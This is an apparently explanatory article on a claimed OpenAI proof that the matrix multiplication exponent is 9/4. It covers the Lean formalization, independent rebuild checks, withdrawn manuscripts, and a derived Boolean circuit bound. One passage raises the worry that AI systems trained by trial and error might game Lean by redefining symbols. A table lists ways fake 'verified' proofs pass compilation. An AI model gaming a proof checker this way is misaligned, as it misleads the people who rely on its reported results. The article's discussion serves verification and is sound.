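The illustration also shows how the proof can give an exact value of ω when η is unknown. A smaller η or a smaller margin below 9/4 would require more rounds, but as long as both are above zero, a finite number of rounds produces the contradiction. The value of η does not affect 9/4, which is the point where a round of compression stops saving anything.

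The October result is a check on this threshold. If the compression had worked for algorithms with an exponent of, say, 2.3, the argument would have contradicted the October algorithms, which reach 2.25. The upper bound of 9/4 comes from multiplying polynomials, and the matching lower bound comes from comparing words in lists.

### The bound for each size

The paper also contains a bound for matrices of a given size. Take any circuit for the product of two n-by-n matrices, with n at least 2. Its multiplications and divisions together number at least

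```
⌈ n^(9/4) / 2 ⌉
```

where the brackets mean rounding up. Additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed numbers are free in this count.

The exponent ω describes long-run growth, but it also gives a lower bound at each matrix size. A lemma by Dario Bini states that, for every n, n^ω is at most the border rank of the n-by-n matrix multiplication tensor. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest r such that sums of r simple arrays come as close as one likes to the tensor. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) proves the lemma over the complex numbers.

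To prove it, start from an approximate identity that multiplies n-by-n matrices with r products. Nesting it k times gives an approximate identity for matrices of size n^k with r^k products. Evaluating this at kD + 1 values of the small parameter ε, for a number D that depends only on the original identity, and combining the results makes it exact. An exact identity for matrices of size m always has at least m^ω products, because otherwise one could apply it repeatedly and get a smaller exponent. So

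```
n^(kω)  ≤  (kD + 1) · r^k
```

Taking the kth root and letting k grow removes the factor kD + 1 and leaves n^ω ≤ r. With ω = 9/4, every exact or approximate bilinear identity for multiplying n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4) products.

General circuits may need half as many multiplications as bilinear identities, because they can multiply expressions that mix entries of both matrices. Let a and a′ be combinations of entries of A, and b and b′ combinations of entries of B. The single product (a + b)(a′ + b′) contains both ab′ and ba′, so one multiplication in a circuit can replace two products in a bilinear identity, but never more. The same limit holds for a division, so the bound has a factor of 1/2.

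At n = 1,024 (2¹⁰), half of n^(9/4) is 2^21.5, or about 2,965,820.8, so every circuit needs at least 2,965,821 multiplications and divisions. Strassen's 1969 method takes about 95 times as many.

| n | Minimum for any circuit | Minimum for bilinear identities | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 | 256 | 512 | 2,401 |
| 1,024 | 2,965,821 | 5,931,642 | 282,475,249 |
| 65,536 | 34,359,738,368 | 68,719,476,736 | about 33.2 trillion |

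The bound is weak for small matrices. It shows only that multiplying 2-by-2 matrices takes at least three multiplications, while mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the minimum is seven. At n = 16 the bound for circuits is 256, the number of entries in the product, and it exceeds n² only for larger matrices.

Within days, Chen used the border rank bound in a paper on how many steps it takes to check a matrix product instead of computing it. He credits the paper's core proof to generative AI. In 1979, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a fast random test for whether AB = C. The test multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes about n² steps, and a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2. Repeating the test makes an error as unlikely as desired.

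Chen proves that a method of checking products of real matrices must take at least a constant times n^ω steps if it is never wrong. This holds whatever the value of ω, and together with the November paper it gives n^(9/4). In exact real arithmetic, random choices therefore reduce the number of steps needed to check a matrix product by a factor that grows as n^(1/4). The constant in Chen's bound is only 1/30, so the bound exceeds the number of entries in the three matrices only when n is above about 66 million.

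### Rectangular matrices

Many applications multiply matrices that are not square. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) defines the general exponent ω(a, b, c) as the infimum of the powers t for which an N^a-by-N^b matrix can be multiplied by an N^b-by-N^c matrix in O(N^t) operations. This exponent is at least the largest of a + b, b + c and a + c, because the two inputs and the output have N^(a+b), N^(b+c) and N^(a+c) entries. For an n-by-n^k matrix times an n^k-by-n matrix, the exponent is therefore at least the larger of 2 and 1 + k.

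The square theorem improves on this for some shapes. Exchanging the roles of the inputs and the output does not change a shape's exponent. Nesting the three versions of the shape above gives a square product of size n^(2+k), because each dimension has length n in two of the versions and n^k in the third. This square product has exponent 9(2 + k)/4. The three versions have equal exponents, which must add up to at least that, so the exponent of the original shape is at least 3(2 + k)/4.

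| k | Bound from sizes | Bound from ω = 9/4 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.0625 | 2.0833 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.625 | 2.6667 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.125 |

The upper bounds from Amanov and colleagues stay at 2 up to k = 1/2. The new lower bound exceeds 2 for every k above 2/3, so the exponent must start to rise somewhere between k = 1/2 and k = 2/3.

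The November paper goes further for at least some shapes. Maier mentions corollaries for products with one short dimension and writes that the Lean formalization includes exact statements for rectangular matrices. The upper bound of Amanov and colleagues, 1 + k + 1/(4k), is a good candidate for the exact value, because it fits the tripod. One can rewrite it as

```
k · (1 + 1/(2k))²
```

The expression in brackets is the total length of a tripod whose feet are at distances 1, 1 and 1/k from one another. Two of its arms have length 1/(2k), and the third has length 1 − 1/(2k). For k = 1, all three arms have length 1/2 and the formula gives 9/4. As k falls, the third arm shrinks, reaching length 0 at k = 1/2, the same value at which the upper bound reaches 2. For smaller k, no such tripod exists. This agreement does not prove a lower bound, but it would be a strange coincidence if the tripod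 were unrelated to the exact rectangular exponents.

### The companion papers

The written proof depends on two companion preprints. Go Check Yourself notes that Theorem 2.2 of the November paper cites them under the labels oaG and oaP. Maier confirms that OpenAI released companion papers on the same day and that they are used to prove the lower bound for distinctness networks. They support step 3 of the outline, so anyone checking that step on paper has to read them too. The Lean version proves the distinctness theorem without importing either text.

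Another paper from that day settles a similar question about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about N·log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a 41-page preprint that determines the minimum as N·(log N)^(1/2), where the exponent 1/2 is exact up to an error that vanishes as N grows. For about a million samples, log₂ N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

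The Fourier paper uses linear circuits, in which each gate computes a weighted sum of two earlier values. Like the distinctness theorem, its result includes a lower bound that exceeds the size of the input by a power of a logarithm. Researchers had long been unable to prove such bounds for natural problems, and Aaronson considered this matching lower bound the real shock of the paper. The shared release date alone does not show that the Fourier paper is one of the two companions, and neither Maier nor Go Check Yourself names it as one.

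### What is familiar and what is new

Several parts of the argument have a long history. Sorting networks date from the 1950s. Reductions are among the most common tools of complexity theory, and Bini's method for turning approximate identities into exact ones dates from around 1980. Tensor networks come from physics, and computer scientists had already proved lower bounds for them as a model of computation, including for counting small patterns in graphs.

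Maier describes the compression as long and new, says that the paper sets out its structure clearly, and leaves it to experts in algebraic complexity to judge. The distinctness theorem is also new, and it was the first part to draw detailed comment from specialists, because of its consequence for Boolean circuits. The price, the tripod and the sphere tensors have attracted much less public discussion, although they produce the number 9/4.

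Aaronson reacted more to the existence of the lower bound than to its method. He wrote that it might take years to understand the new solutions, but that he assumes proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless there is information to the contrary.

Shpilka's late-October exposition covers only the upper bound, and by early December no specialist had published a comparable account of the lower bound. That is little evidence about the quality of the argument, because the November paper had been public for only eleven days and is more than eight times as long as the 13-page October proof. Shpilka's exposition appeared three weeks after OpenAI released that shorter proof.

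## How the proof was checked by computer

OpenAI published a Lean version of the theorem and its proof, about 258,000 lines long, alongside the November paper. A computer can check every step of the proof, but not whether the formal statement means the same as "ω = 9/4". To confirm that, people have to read the statement and its definitions, which are in a short file, but they don't have to read the proof.

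### What Lean checks

Every theorem in Lean consists of a name, a statement and a proof, as in this complete example:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement comes after the colon and the proof after `:=`. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, which makes Lean work out both sides and compare them. Longer proofs use many other commands, some of which make Lean search for an argument. Lean converts them all into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. A fault elsewhere in Lean may block a correct proof, but it should not get a false one past the kernel. The author's reputation plays no part in the check, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing "expertise and persuasion from the picture".

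The kernel does not check whether symbols have their usual meaning. In a post on the Lean forum, Rute (2025) gave a two-line example that redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean's tools still display the result as "1 + 0 = 0". Rute worried that AI systems trained by trial and error could discover such tricks and use them repeatedly.

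Sonny tested seven small files in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a page on the site Go Check Yourself. All seven compile without errors, but only the first proves what it appears to prove.

| Theorem | Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | none | |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | an extra axiom that asserts it | a limit on axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | a placeholder instead of a proof | a limit on axioms |
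| 2 + 2 = 5 | the kernel check is switched off | running the stored proof through a kernel again |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | the number system contains only one number | reading the statement |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | the plus sign has a new meaning | reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime | the definition of "prime" lacks a condition | reading the definitions |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Automated checks can catch the extra axiom, the placeholder and the disabled kernel. The last three files pass every automated check that Sonny ran, because each contains a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

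### The formal definition of ω

Maier read the file with OpenAI's formal statement and describes it as short and readable. It defines the exponent through straight-line programs, which are arithmetic circuits without division, written as lists of instructions. This program computes one entry of a 2-by-2 product:

```
t₁ = a₁₁ · b₁₁
t₂ = a₁₂ · b₂₁
t₃ = t₁ + t₂
```

Computing one entry of a 2-by-2 matrix product takes three operations. The schoolbook method for the whole product takes 12, and Strassen's takes 25, because the count includes additions. The file then defines ω in the usual way, from how the smallest possible count for n-by-n matrices grows with n. The theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field, which covers both the upper and the lower bound.

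The outputs must equal the matrix product as polynomials, which is stricter than giving the right numbers. In the two-element field, for example, x² and x have the same value at both 0 and 1, but they are different polynomials. A program that produced x² where the product has x would therefore not meet the definition, even though it would give the right numbers for every input of zeros and ones.

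Some formal statements are much easier to check than the one about ω, which comes with its own definitions of a program, its operation count and the exponent that a reader must also check. The statement of the October result on the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long, by Leech and colleagues' count, and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean.

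The value 9/4 is some evidence that the definitions are right. If they had described an easier or harder task, its exponent would probably not have been 9/4, which Amanov and colleagues had proved a month earlier to be an upper bound for every field.

### Comparator and the three axioms

OpenAI packaged the statement as a challenge for a program called Comparator. A challenge contains a statement without a proof, and the user supplies the proof separately in a solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, using only the permitted axioms. The FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes the program as a "trustworthy judge for Lean proofs" on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. Lean's developers also use Comparator to judge entries on a public leaderboard of AI-written proofs.

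Comparator protects readers against a trick hidden in a very long proof. If line 200,000 of the solution gave the plus sign a new meaning and this changed the theorem, the theorem would no longer match the challenge. Comparator cannot detect a wrong definition in the challenge itself, so somebody has to read that file.

The permitted axioms are the three that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses. Lean calls them `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`:

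- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty;
- if one groups objects by a relation, related objects count as the same object.

Go Check Yourself found that the proof of ω = 9/4 depends only on these axioms. It also found no placeholders in OpenAI's code and no definitions whose contents are hidden from the rest of the proof.

### The size of the code and who wrote it

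The formal proof has 257,771 lines in 592 modules, or files. It has about 2,300 lines per page of the paper and is more than twelve times as long as OpenAI's formalization of the October upper bound. The distinctness theorem and everything it depends on take up 168,333 lines, about 65% of the total, in 309 modules. Some of those lines are general-purpose material that the rest of the proof also uses.

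OpenAI has not said who or what wrote the November code. For its ten results in August, OpenAI wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that the model "formalized each argument in a Lean certificate". In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more "as we obtain them", which leaves open whether a model, its staff or an outside partner produced them.

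An AI model almost certainly wrote the November code too. If the work began after the October release, it averaged about 5,300 lines a day for seven weeks, far more than people could write by hand, though part of the code may be older. AI systems were already producing much larger formalizations. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines. The internal model that found the matrix multiplication proof may have formalized it as well, or OpenAI may have used GPT-6 Astra again.

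The kernel applies the same rules to all code, so which model did the work makes no difference to the logic of the proof, but it can matter for the definitions. Quanta Magazine describes a paper from Meta in May 2026 that claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks and was "riddled with errors". It also quotes or cites experts who were satisfied with later formalizations by Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math.

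### What the paper contains beyond the formal theorem

The Lean theorem covers the central claim of the paper, but not everything in it.

| Result in the paper | In OpenAI's Lean code | Step that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 9/4 without division, over every field | yes | none needed |
| ω = 9/4 with division | no | Strassen's removal of divisions |
| At least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for each n | no | Bini's lemma and a factor of two |
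| Distinctness theorem for tensor networks | yes | none needed |
| The same kind of bound for Boolean circuits | no | a translation that Go Check Yourself later proved in Lean |

Division matters only for the lower bound. A program without division is still valid when division is allowed, so the upper bound carries over. The lower bound requires showing that division can't make matrix multiplication much faster. Maier points out that Strassen showed this for infinite fields in 1973.

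Suppose a program with divisions multiplies n-by-n matrices. First choose two fixed matrices P and Q for which it never divides by zero. To multiply X and Y, run the program on P + X and Q + Y. Its output is

```
(P + X)(Q + Y)  =  PQ + PY + XQ + XY
```

PQ is constant, PY and XQ have degree one in the entries of X and Y, and XY has degree two. The product we want is therefore the degree-two part of the output. We split every intermediate result by degree in the same way and keep only the parts of degree zero, one and two, since the higher parts never affect the lower ones.

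Divisions then turn into multiplications. If u has no constant part, dividing by 1 − u is the same as multiplying by

```
1 + u + u² + u³ + …
```

and only the first three terms matter, because u³ has degree at least three. One can work out all the constant parts in advance, since they do not depend on X or Y. Each step of the old program then becomes at most eight steps of the new one. A factor of eight leaves the exponent unchanged.

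In a finite field, suitable matrices P and Q may not exist. For example, x² + x is zero at both elements of the two-element field, so a program that divides by it would divide by zero at every starting point. For any single matrix size, using a larger finite field that contains the small one solves the problem. One can then apply the method repeatedly to blocks, as in Strassen's 1969 algorithm, and simulate each operation in the larger field with a fixed number of operations in the smaller one. Choosing a large enough matrix size brings the exponent arbitrarily close to that of the original programs.

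Go Check Yourself, citing OpenAI's documentation, notes that the Lean code also omits the bound for each n. That bound follows from ω = 9/4 by the short argument with approximate identities given earlier. A person can check this argument in an afternoon, far less time than the 111 pages behind ω = 9/4 would take.

The formal proof uses Mathlib and the three axioms to prove the results that the paper takes from its two companion preprints. Maier's warning that the argument depends on other new manuscripts therefore applies only to the written proof.

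The paper's proof and the Lean proof need not agree line by line. Lean confirms the theorem but does not check the paper's text, so the paper could contain a misprinted formula or a slightly wrong intermediate claim without affecting the formal proof. Such errors are common even in published mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

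### The rebuild by Go Check Yourself

On 5 December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the version of OpenAI's proof posted on 24 November, using its own build file and an unmodified copy of Mathlib. It did not run any of OpenAI's build scripts, a sensible precaution because a script can execute any command, including one that interferes with the check. The build consisted of 9,517 jobs, most of them presumably for Mathlib files, and finished without an error.

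The file with the disabled kernel check shows that a successful build is not enough, so Go Check Yourself ran two further programs on the result. The first, `leanchecker`, sends the stored proofs through Lean's own kernel again. According to a description of a similar tool on Reservoir, this re-checks each declaration (an individual definition, theorem or axiom) and raises an error if the kernel does not accept one. The second, `nanoda`, is a separate checker written in the programming language Rust, and it checked 95,910 declarations. Both programs accepted the proof.

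The second checker guards against mistakes in Lean's kernel, which is written in C++. A false proof would pass both programs only if they had matching bugs. Lean's developers maintain a public test suite for such checkers and especially want to add examples that a checker should reject.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists four basic questions for anyone who claims a proof: whether the code is in a properly organized repository, whether the repository compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms. The rebuild answers all four for ω = 9/4.

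Little is known about who runs the site. Its catalogue, Sonny's *Reports & Benchmarks*, gives no surname or institution. It lists 107 works, many of them Sonny's own reports on subjects from the three-body problem to particle physics. Several are labelled "External (0)", apparently a count of outside checks.

This anonymity matters less for a rebuild than it would for an opinion about the proof, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the run and compare the results. Go Check Yourself published the exact versions of the code, Lean and Mathlib, along with checksums that reveal any change to the files. Readers who don't repeat the run have to trust that it took place as described.

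Maier wrote on 30 November that nobody had reported an independent run of Comparator or a public assessment by a specialist. He had read the statement but had not built the code or run the check. Go Check Yourself reported a build five days later, though the summary of its audit does not mention Comparator. A Comparator run would confirm mechanically that the proof Sonny rebuilt is a proof of the statement Maier read.

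### OpenAI's own review

OpenAI has said little about what its staff checked. According to thezvi's post, people used the model in August to turn the ten arguments into manuscripts. The October announcement describes no review of the proofs by employees. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*'s summary of the repository's notes, the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI has not described any staff review of the November paper.

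The Lean folder contains a file, `formalization.yaml`, with a field for the review status. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the same kind of file in the August release listed twelve main results, each with its Lean name, location and axioms. A reader could compare these twelve statements with the papers instead of working through 249 pages. The status in November was "unchecked", whereas in August it had been "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent had done such a review.

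This word refers to review. It does not mean that the proof had failed to compile or that nobody had run the kernel. The contrast with August suggests that OpenAI had not recorded even an AI agent's comparison of the formal statements with the written ones. The file is at the top of the Lean folder, so the status may describe the whole collection rather than the ω theorem in particular. OpenAI may also have compared the statements without updating the field.

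Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one outside the company had yet confirmed the match for any of the formalized problem statements in the October results. They put the share of those results with a formal proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. The figures may differ because one counts manuscripts and the other counts problems.

### The withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 October manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. All three were about algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and none had a Lean proof. One concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture for certain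 eight-dimensional shapes.

That manuscript is dated 18 September, and OpenAI did not catch the error in the 18 days before the release. Outside readers did part of the checking after publication. A company spokesperson, quoted in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects errors promptly where it can, and withdraws papers that it cannot repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts.

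OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. 金融界 lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. Together the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This percentage doesn't measure the error rate for results without Lean proofs, because most of the manuscripts had received little scrutiny after a day or so, and some of the revisions only made the text clearer.

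Lean catches sign errors. If a proof needs +1 and the calculation gives −1, Lean's kernel rejects the step, however plausible the surrounding text looks. Lean would also have kept the error out of the two dependent papers, because neither could have used a result without a valid proof.

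## Who wrote the paper and what outside researchers found in it

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but hardly anyone can learn from it why. Mathematicians who want to understand why ω is 9/4 have to read the 111-page paper, which is difficult. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both tried. On 4 December, ten days after OpenAI posted the paper, New Scientist reported that they had noticed a second major result in it, about a different problem.

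### Who wrote the text

The paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author, but Faisal writes that the internal model wrote it. The repository likewise describes the whole collection as mainly the work of one model. These accounts leave unclear whether a person edited the text afterwards.

According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, OpenAI said that its system produced the mathematical arguments for the ten August results and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. In October, the company mentioned human editing for only one paper, the one on the Riemann zeta function. Most of the other October manuscripts therefore probably went online much as the model wrote them. OpenAI has not said whether people edited the November paper. Its length alone would not have prevented editing, since people edited the zeta paper, which Leech and colleagues put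 at 199 pages.

The November paper names no one who could explain a step to a reader who gets stuck, and outsiders cannot ask the model either. With an ordinary preprint, a reader can write to the author, even if the author used AI. Aaronson mentions a preprint from the same month, under Yupan Liu's name, in which Liu settled a question about quantum proofs with help from AI.

OpenAI keeps a public revision log in the repository, and Retraction Watch links to the entry in which the company announced the three October withdrawals. Each manuscript's folder name includes the title and a date, so a citation can point to a particular version. Go Check Yourself recorded a checksum of the November PDF, which would reveal any later change to the file, even one that OpenAI did not log.

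### How the paper reads

Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" in remarks to New Scientist quoted by Faisal. He added that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the result about lists. Maier, who read the paper in November for his newsletter, found its structure "laid out clearly", but he also called it long and noted that it relies heavily on other new manuscripts.

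The two may have been judging different things, since a paper can have a sensible plan and still be very hard to follow line by line. The outline of the argument is easy to state: a faster algorithm would shrink a network below its minimum size. Most of the paper builds the smaller networks, and Maier left that part to specialists.

OpenAI had promised better-written papers seven weeks earlier, but if Zamir's description is fair, that promise had little effect on this one. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops, and this paper is an obvious candidate for them. Mathematicians rewrote the 13-page upper bound within weeks without such help, but the lower bound is much longer and also depends on two companion papers. Constantin quotes the mathematicians advising OpenAI, who had described the October publication as "the beginning, not the completion".

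Aaronson thinks mathematicians can accept a result before they understand its proof. His working assumption is that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, even if understanding them takes years, because the companies have a record of backing up their claims with Lean proofs. He has no patience for critics who seize on a small mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version, or on unused parts of the Lean code.

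The assumption is safest where a Lean proof exists, as it does for ω = 9/4, and less safe for papers without one, such as the three that OpenAI withdrew in October. Zamir accepts the result about lists and objects to how the paper presents it, so his complaint is not the kind that Aaronson was dismissing. Aaronson wrote that the old questions were now getting answers instead of being "slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". Researchers used to learn the subject from those clues, and a badly written paper leaves them to work backwards from the answer.

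### The result that Zamir and Williams noticed

The result comes from the distinctness theorem, which sets a minimum size for tensor networks that test a list for repeats. Zamir and Williams saw that it also sets a minimum size for Boolean circuits, a basic model of computation built from yes-or-no gates. The number of gates has to grow faster than the number of input bits.

Faisal writes that OpenAI had not flagged the result anywhere in the paper. But Go Check Yourself found that Proposition 2.3 already contains, in prose, the step from Boolean circuits to tensor networks. The proposition's internal label is "finitefield", which suggests it was mainly about the choice of number system. So the model had written down both the theorem and the link to circuits, and a reader could combine them to get the circuit bound.

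Zamir and Williams pointed out that Proposition 2.3 was big news. Specialists would recognise it as a kind of bound that, according to Faisal, researchers had been trying to prove for element distinctness since the early 1970s, but someone who doesn't know the history of circuit complexity could read it as a routine remark.

### What was known about circuits before

A circuit that depends on all n of its input bits needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate combines only two values into one. It is hard to prove that a particular problem needs many more.

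Hard problems certainly exist. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that there are far more yes-or-no functions of n bits than small circuits, so most functions need roughly 2^n/n gates. But his argument does not identify any specific hard function.

For specific, naturally occurring problems, the bounds before November were, in Faisal's words, "merely linear", meaning a constant times n. The record for circuits with arbitrary two-input gates was about 3.1n, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022 for a specially chosen function. Researchers usually obtained such bounds by fixing one input bit at a time and showing that each fixed bit makes a few gates unnecessary. If at least three gates disappear for each of n bits, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. To get beyond a constant times n this way, the number of gates removed per bit would have to grow with n.

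Researchers had already proved stronger bounds for element distinctness in more restricted settings. Michael Ben-Or proved in 1983 that an algorithm limited to arithmetic and comparisons on the list's numbers as whole units needs on the order of N·log N steps for N numbers. His bound does not apply to circuits, which can operate on individual bits. A method Eduard Nechiporuk published in 1966 gives a bound of about n²/log n for formulas, which are circuits that may use each gate's output only once. Ordinary circuits may use an output any number of times, which had prevented anyone from proving a superlinear bound for them.

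### From tensor networks to circuits

The derivation starts by turning a circuit into a tensor network. Each gate becomes a node with three legs, two for the bits going in and one for the bit coming out. The node's entry is 1 if the outgoing bit matches the gate's output for the two incoming bits, and 0 otherwise. Since no node may have more than three legs, a value used in several places passes through copying nodes, whose entry is 1 only if all three bits agree.

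As an example, take the circuit that computes (a AND b) XOR a, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ:

```
a ── C ─────────── XOR ── O
     │              │
     └──── AND ─────┘
            │
b ──────────┘
```

C copies the bit a. The node O has a single leg, with entry 1 for the bit 1 and entry 0 for the bit 0. If a = 1 and b = 0, the AND gate must give 0 and the XOR gate must give 1. Every other assignment contradicts some gate or copying node and contributes 0. The remaining assignment has product 1, so the value of the network equals the output of the circuit.

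For a circuit with n input bits and s gates, one way to arrive at the limit of n + 3s + 2 nodes that Go Check Yourself proved is as follows, after removing any gates whose output has no effect:

- s nodes for the gates;
- at most 2s + 1 copying nodes, because the gates have 2s inputs between them and the circuit has one output;
- at most n nodes to close off input bits that the circuit ignores;
- one node for the output.

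The example has two input bits and two gates, so the formula allows ten nodes, and the network above uses four.

For a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each, n = 2w·2^w, and the distinctness theorem requires more than n·w^η nodes, for some η above zero, once w is large enough. Combining this with the limit above gives

```
n + 3s + 2  >  n · w^η

s  >  (n · w^η − n − 2) / 3
```

For large w, the term n·w^η dominates. The logarithm of n to base 2 is w + 1 + log₂ w, which is never more than 2w, so w is at least half of log₂ n. The number of gates is therefore at least a constant times

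```
n · (log n)^η
```

Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes on the order of n·log n gates, so the true minimum is somewhere between the two.

The bound depends heavily on η, whose value is still unknown. The table shows how large w would have to be for the new bound to exceed 3.1n.

| If η were | The new bound exceeds 3.1n for w above about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 106 |
| 0.1 | 13 billion |
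| 0.01 | 10¹⁰¹ |

A list with w = 106 already has about 8 × 10³¹ words, and the theorem may start to apply only at much larger sizes. For any list a computer could store, the old linear bounds may still be the best available. The new bound matters because it eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n as the list grows.

### The Lean proof of the circuit bound

OpenAI's Lean code covers tensor networks but not Boolean circuits. Zamir told New Scientist that extending the check to circuits would take only a little more mathematics, and that he was confident the bound was correct. Go Check Yourself published such an extension the next day, along with its rebuild of OpenAI's code.

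Its formal circuits may use all 16 possible two-input gates and reuse any gate's output without limit, so the bound doesn't depend on restricting the circuits. The Lean theorem gives a minimum of (n·w^η − 3n)/4, which is slightly weaker than the formula above but has the same growth. It assumes OpenAI's distinctness theorem, which OpenAI's own code proves, so the two together give a complete formal proof of the circuit bound.

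Go Check Yourself also proves in Lean that circuits that test for repeats exist, by constructing one for every w from 1 upwards. Otherwise, a mistake in the definitions could have meant that no circuit counted as testing for repeats, and a statement about every such circuit would have been true but worthless. The constructed circuit compares each pair of words bit by bit and then combines the answers. For w = 10, it uses about 21 million gates, well within the limit of 4n², or about 1.7 billion, proved in Lean. Go Check Yourself also reports two further tests, in each of which the checking process rejected a deliberately planted error.

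### P versus NP

The finding attracted attention largely because it bears on P versus NP. One way to prove that P ≠ NP would be to find a problem whose solutions are easy to check but which requires more gates than any fixed power of n. The new bound, n·(log n)^η with η at most 1, is far too small for this, since even n^1.01 eventually outgrows it. Element distinctness also can't be the hard problem, because sorting solves it quickly.

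The hope is that the same method might give larger bounds for harder problems. Until this result, researchers had been unable to prove any superlinear bound for a problem of this kind, and some doubted that they ever would. Faisal reports an illustrative estimate that Zamir gave New Scientist, in which the chance of a proof might have risen to 5% from the 1% he would have given the day before. Zamir stressed that a proof is still unlikely. Specialists can't easily be more precise while they don't understand how the argument for lists works, because they can't tell which parts depend on special features of lists.

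Aaronson was much more optimistic, and he had not yet heard about the circuit bound. On 25 November he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He was reacting to the lower bound on ω, to OpenAI's matching bound for the Fourier transform, and to proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both his view and Zamir's were impressions. Aaronson was extrapolating from how fast the AI systems were settling old questions, while Zamir was reacting to one new bound.

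### Recognising an important result

Faisal concludes that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the circuit bound. The evidence is that the company did not point it out, though it had good reason to advertise a first of this kind, and did not answer New Scientist's request for comment. But Aaronson remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer bothered with press releases and simply uploaded papers, so silence about one proposition is weak evidence that nobody had read it. OpenAI added nine manuscripts to the repository that day, and its staff may well not have studied all of them closely.

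Faisal also writes that nobody had asked the model to prove the bound. This is probably true, since the paper uses the distinctness theorem only as a step towards its result on ω, but we can't confirm it without the prompt.

Zamir concluded that the model had solved its task but did not identify the significance of something it proved along the way. In his view, people are still needed, for now, to judge which questions are worth asking and which ideas are important.

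The episode partly supports him. The model wrote out the theorem and the link to circuits but left out the one sentence explaining why the result mattered to specialists. Human authors would have put that sentence in the abstract. It took two people who knew the field to see why the result mattered. The remaining mathematics was minor by comparison, as the quick Lean proof confirmed.

A case from the October release points the other way. The Unique Games Conjecture came up there only as a subgoal, but its proof became a separate paper, so its importance had been recognised, possibly by the model or a member of staff. The conjecture was easier to recognise than the circuit bound because it has a name and a large literature. To recognise the circuit bound, a reader had to connect a technical statement about tensor networks with an old difficulty in a neighbouring field.

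It is also possible that the model could have made the connection if someone had asked. Proving ω = 9/4 and writing a paper about it doesn't particularly call for listing consequences for other subjects. Because the paper is public, outsiders can test this without OpenAI's internal model. They could give the paper to another capable model that has no internet access and no knowledge of the New Scientist report, and ask which intermediate results would interest specialists in other areas. If that model picked out the circuit bound, it would seem more likely that OpenAI's model missed the connection in November because nobody asked about it than because it was unable to make it.
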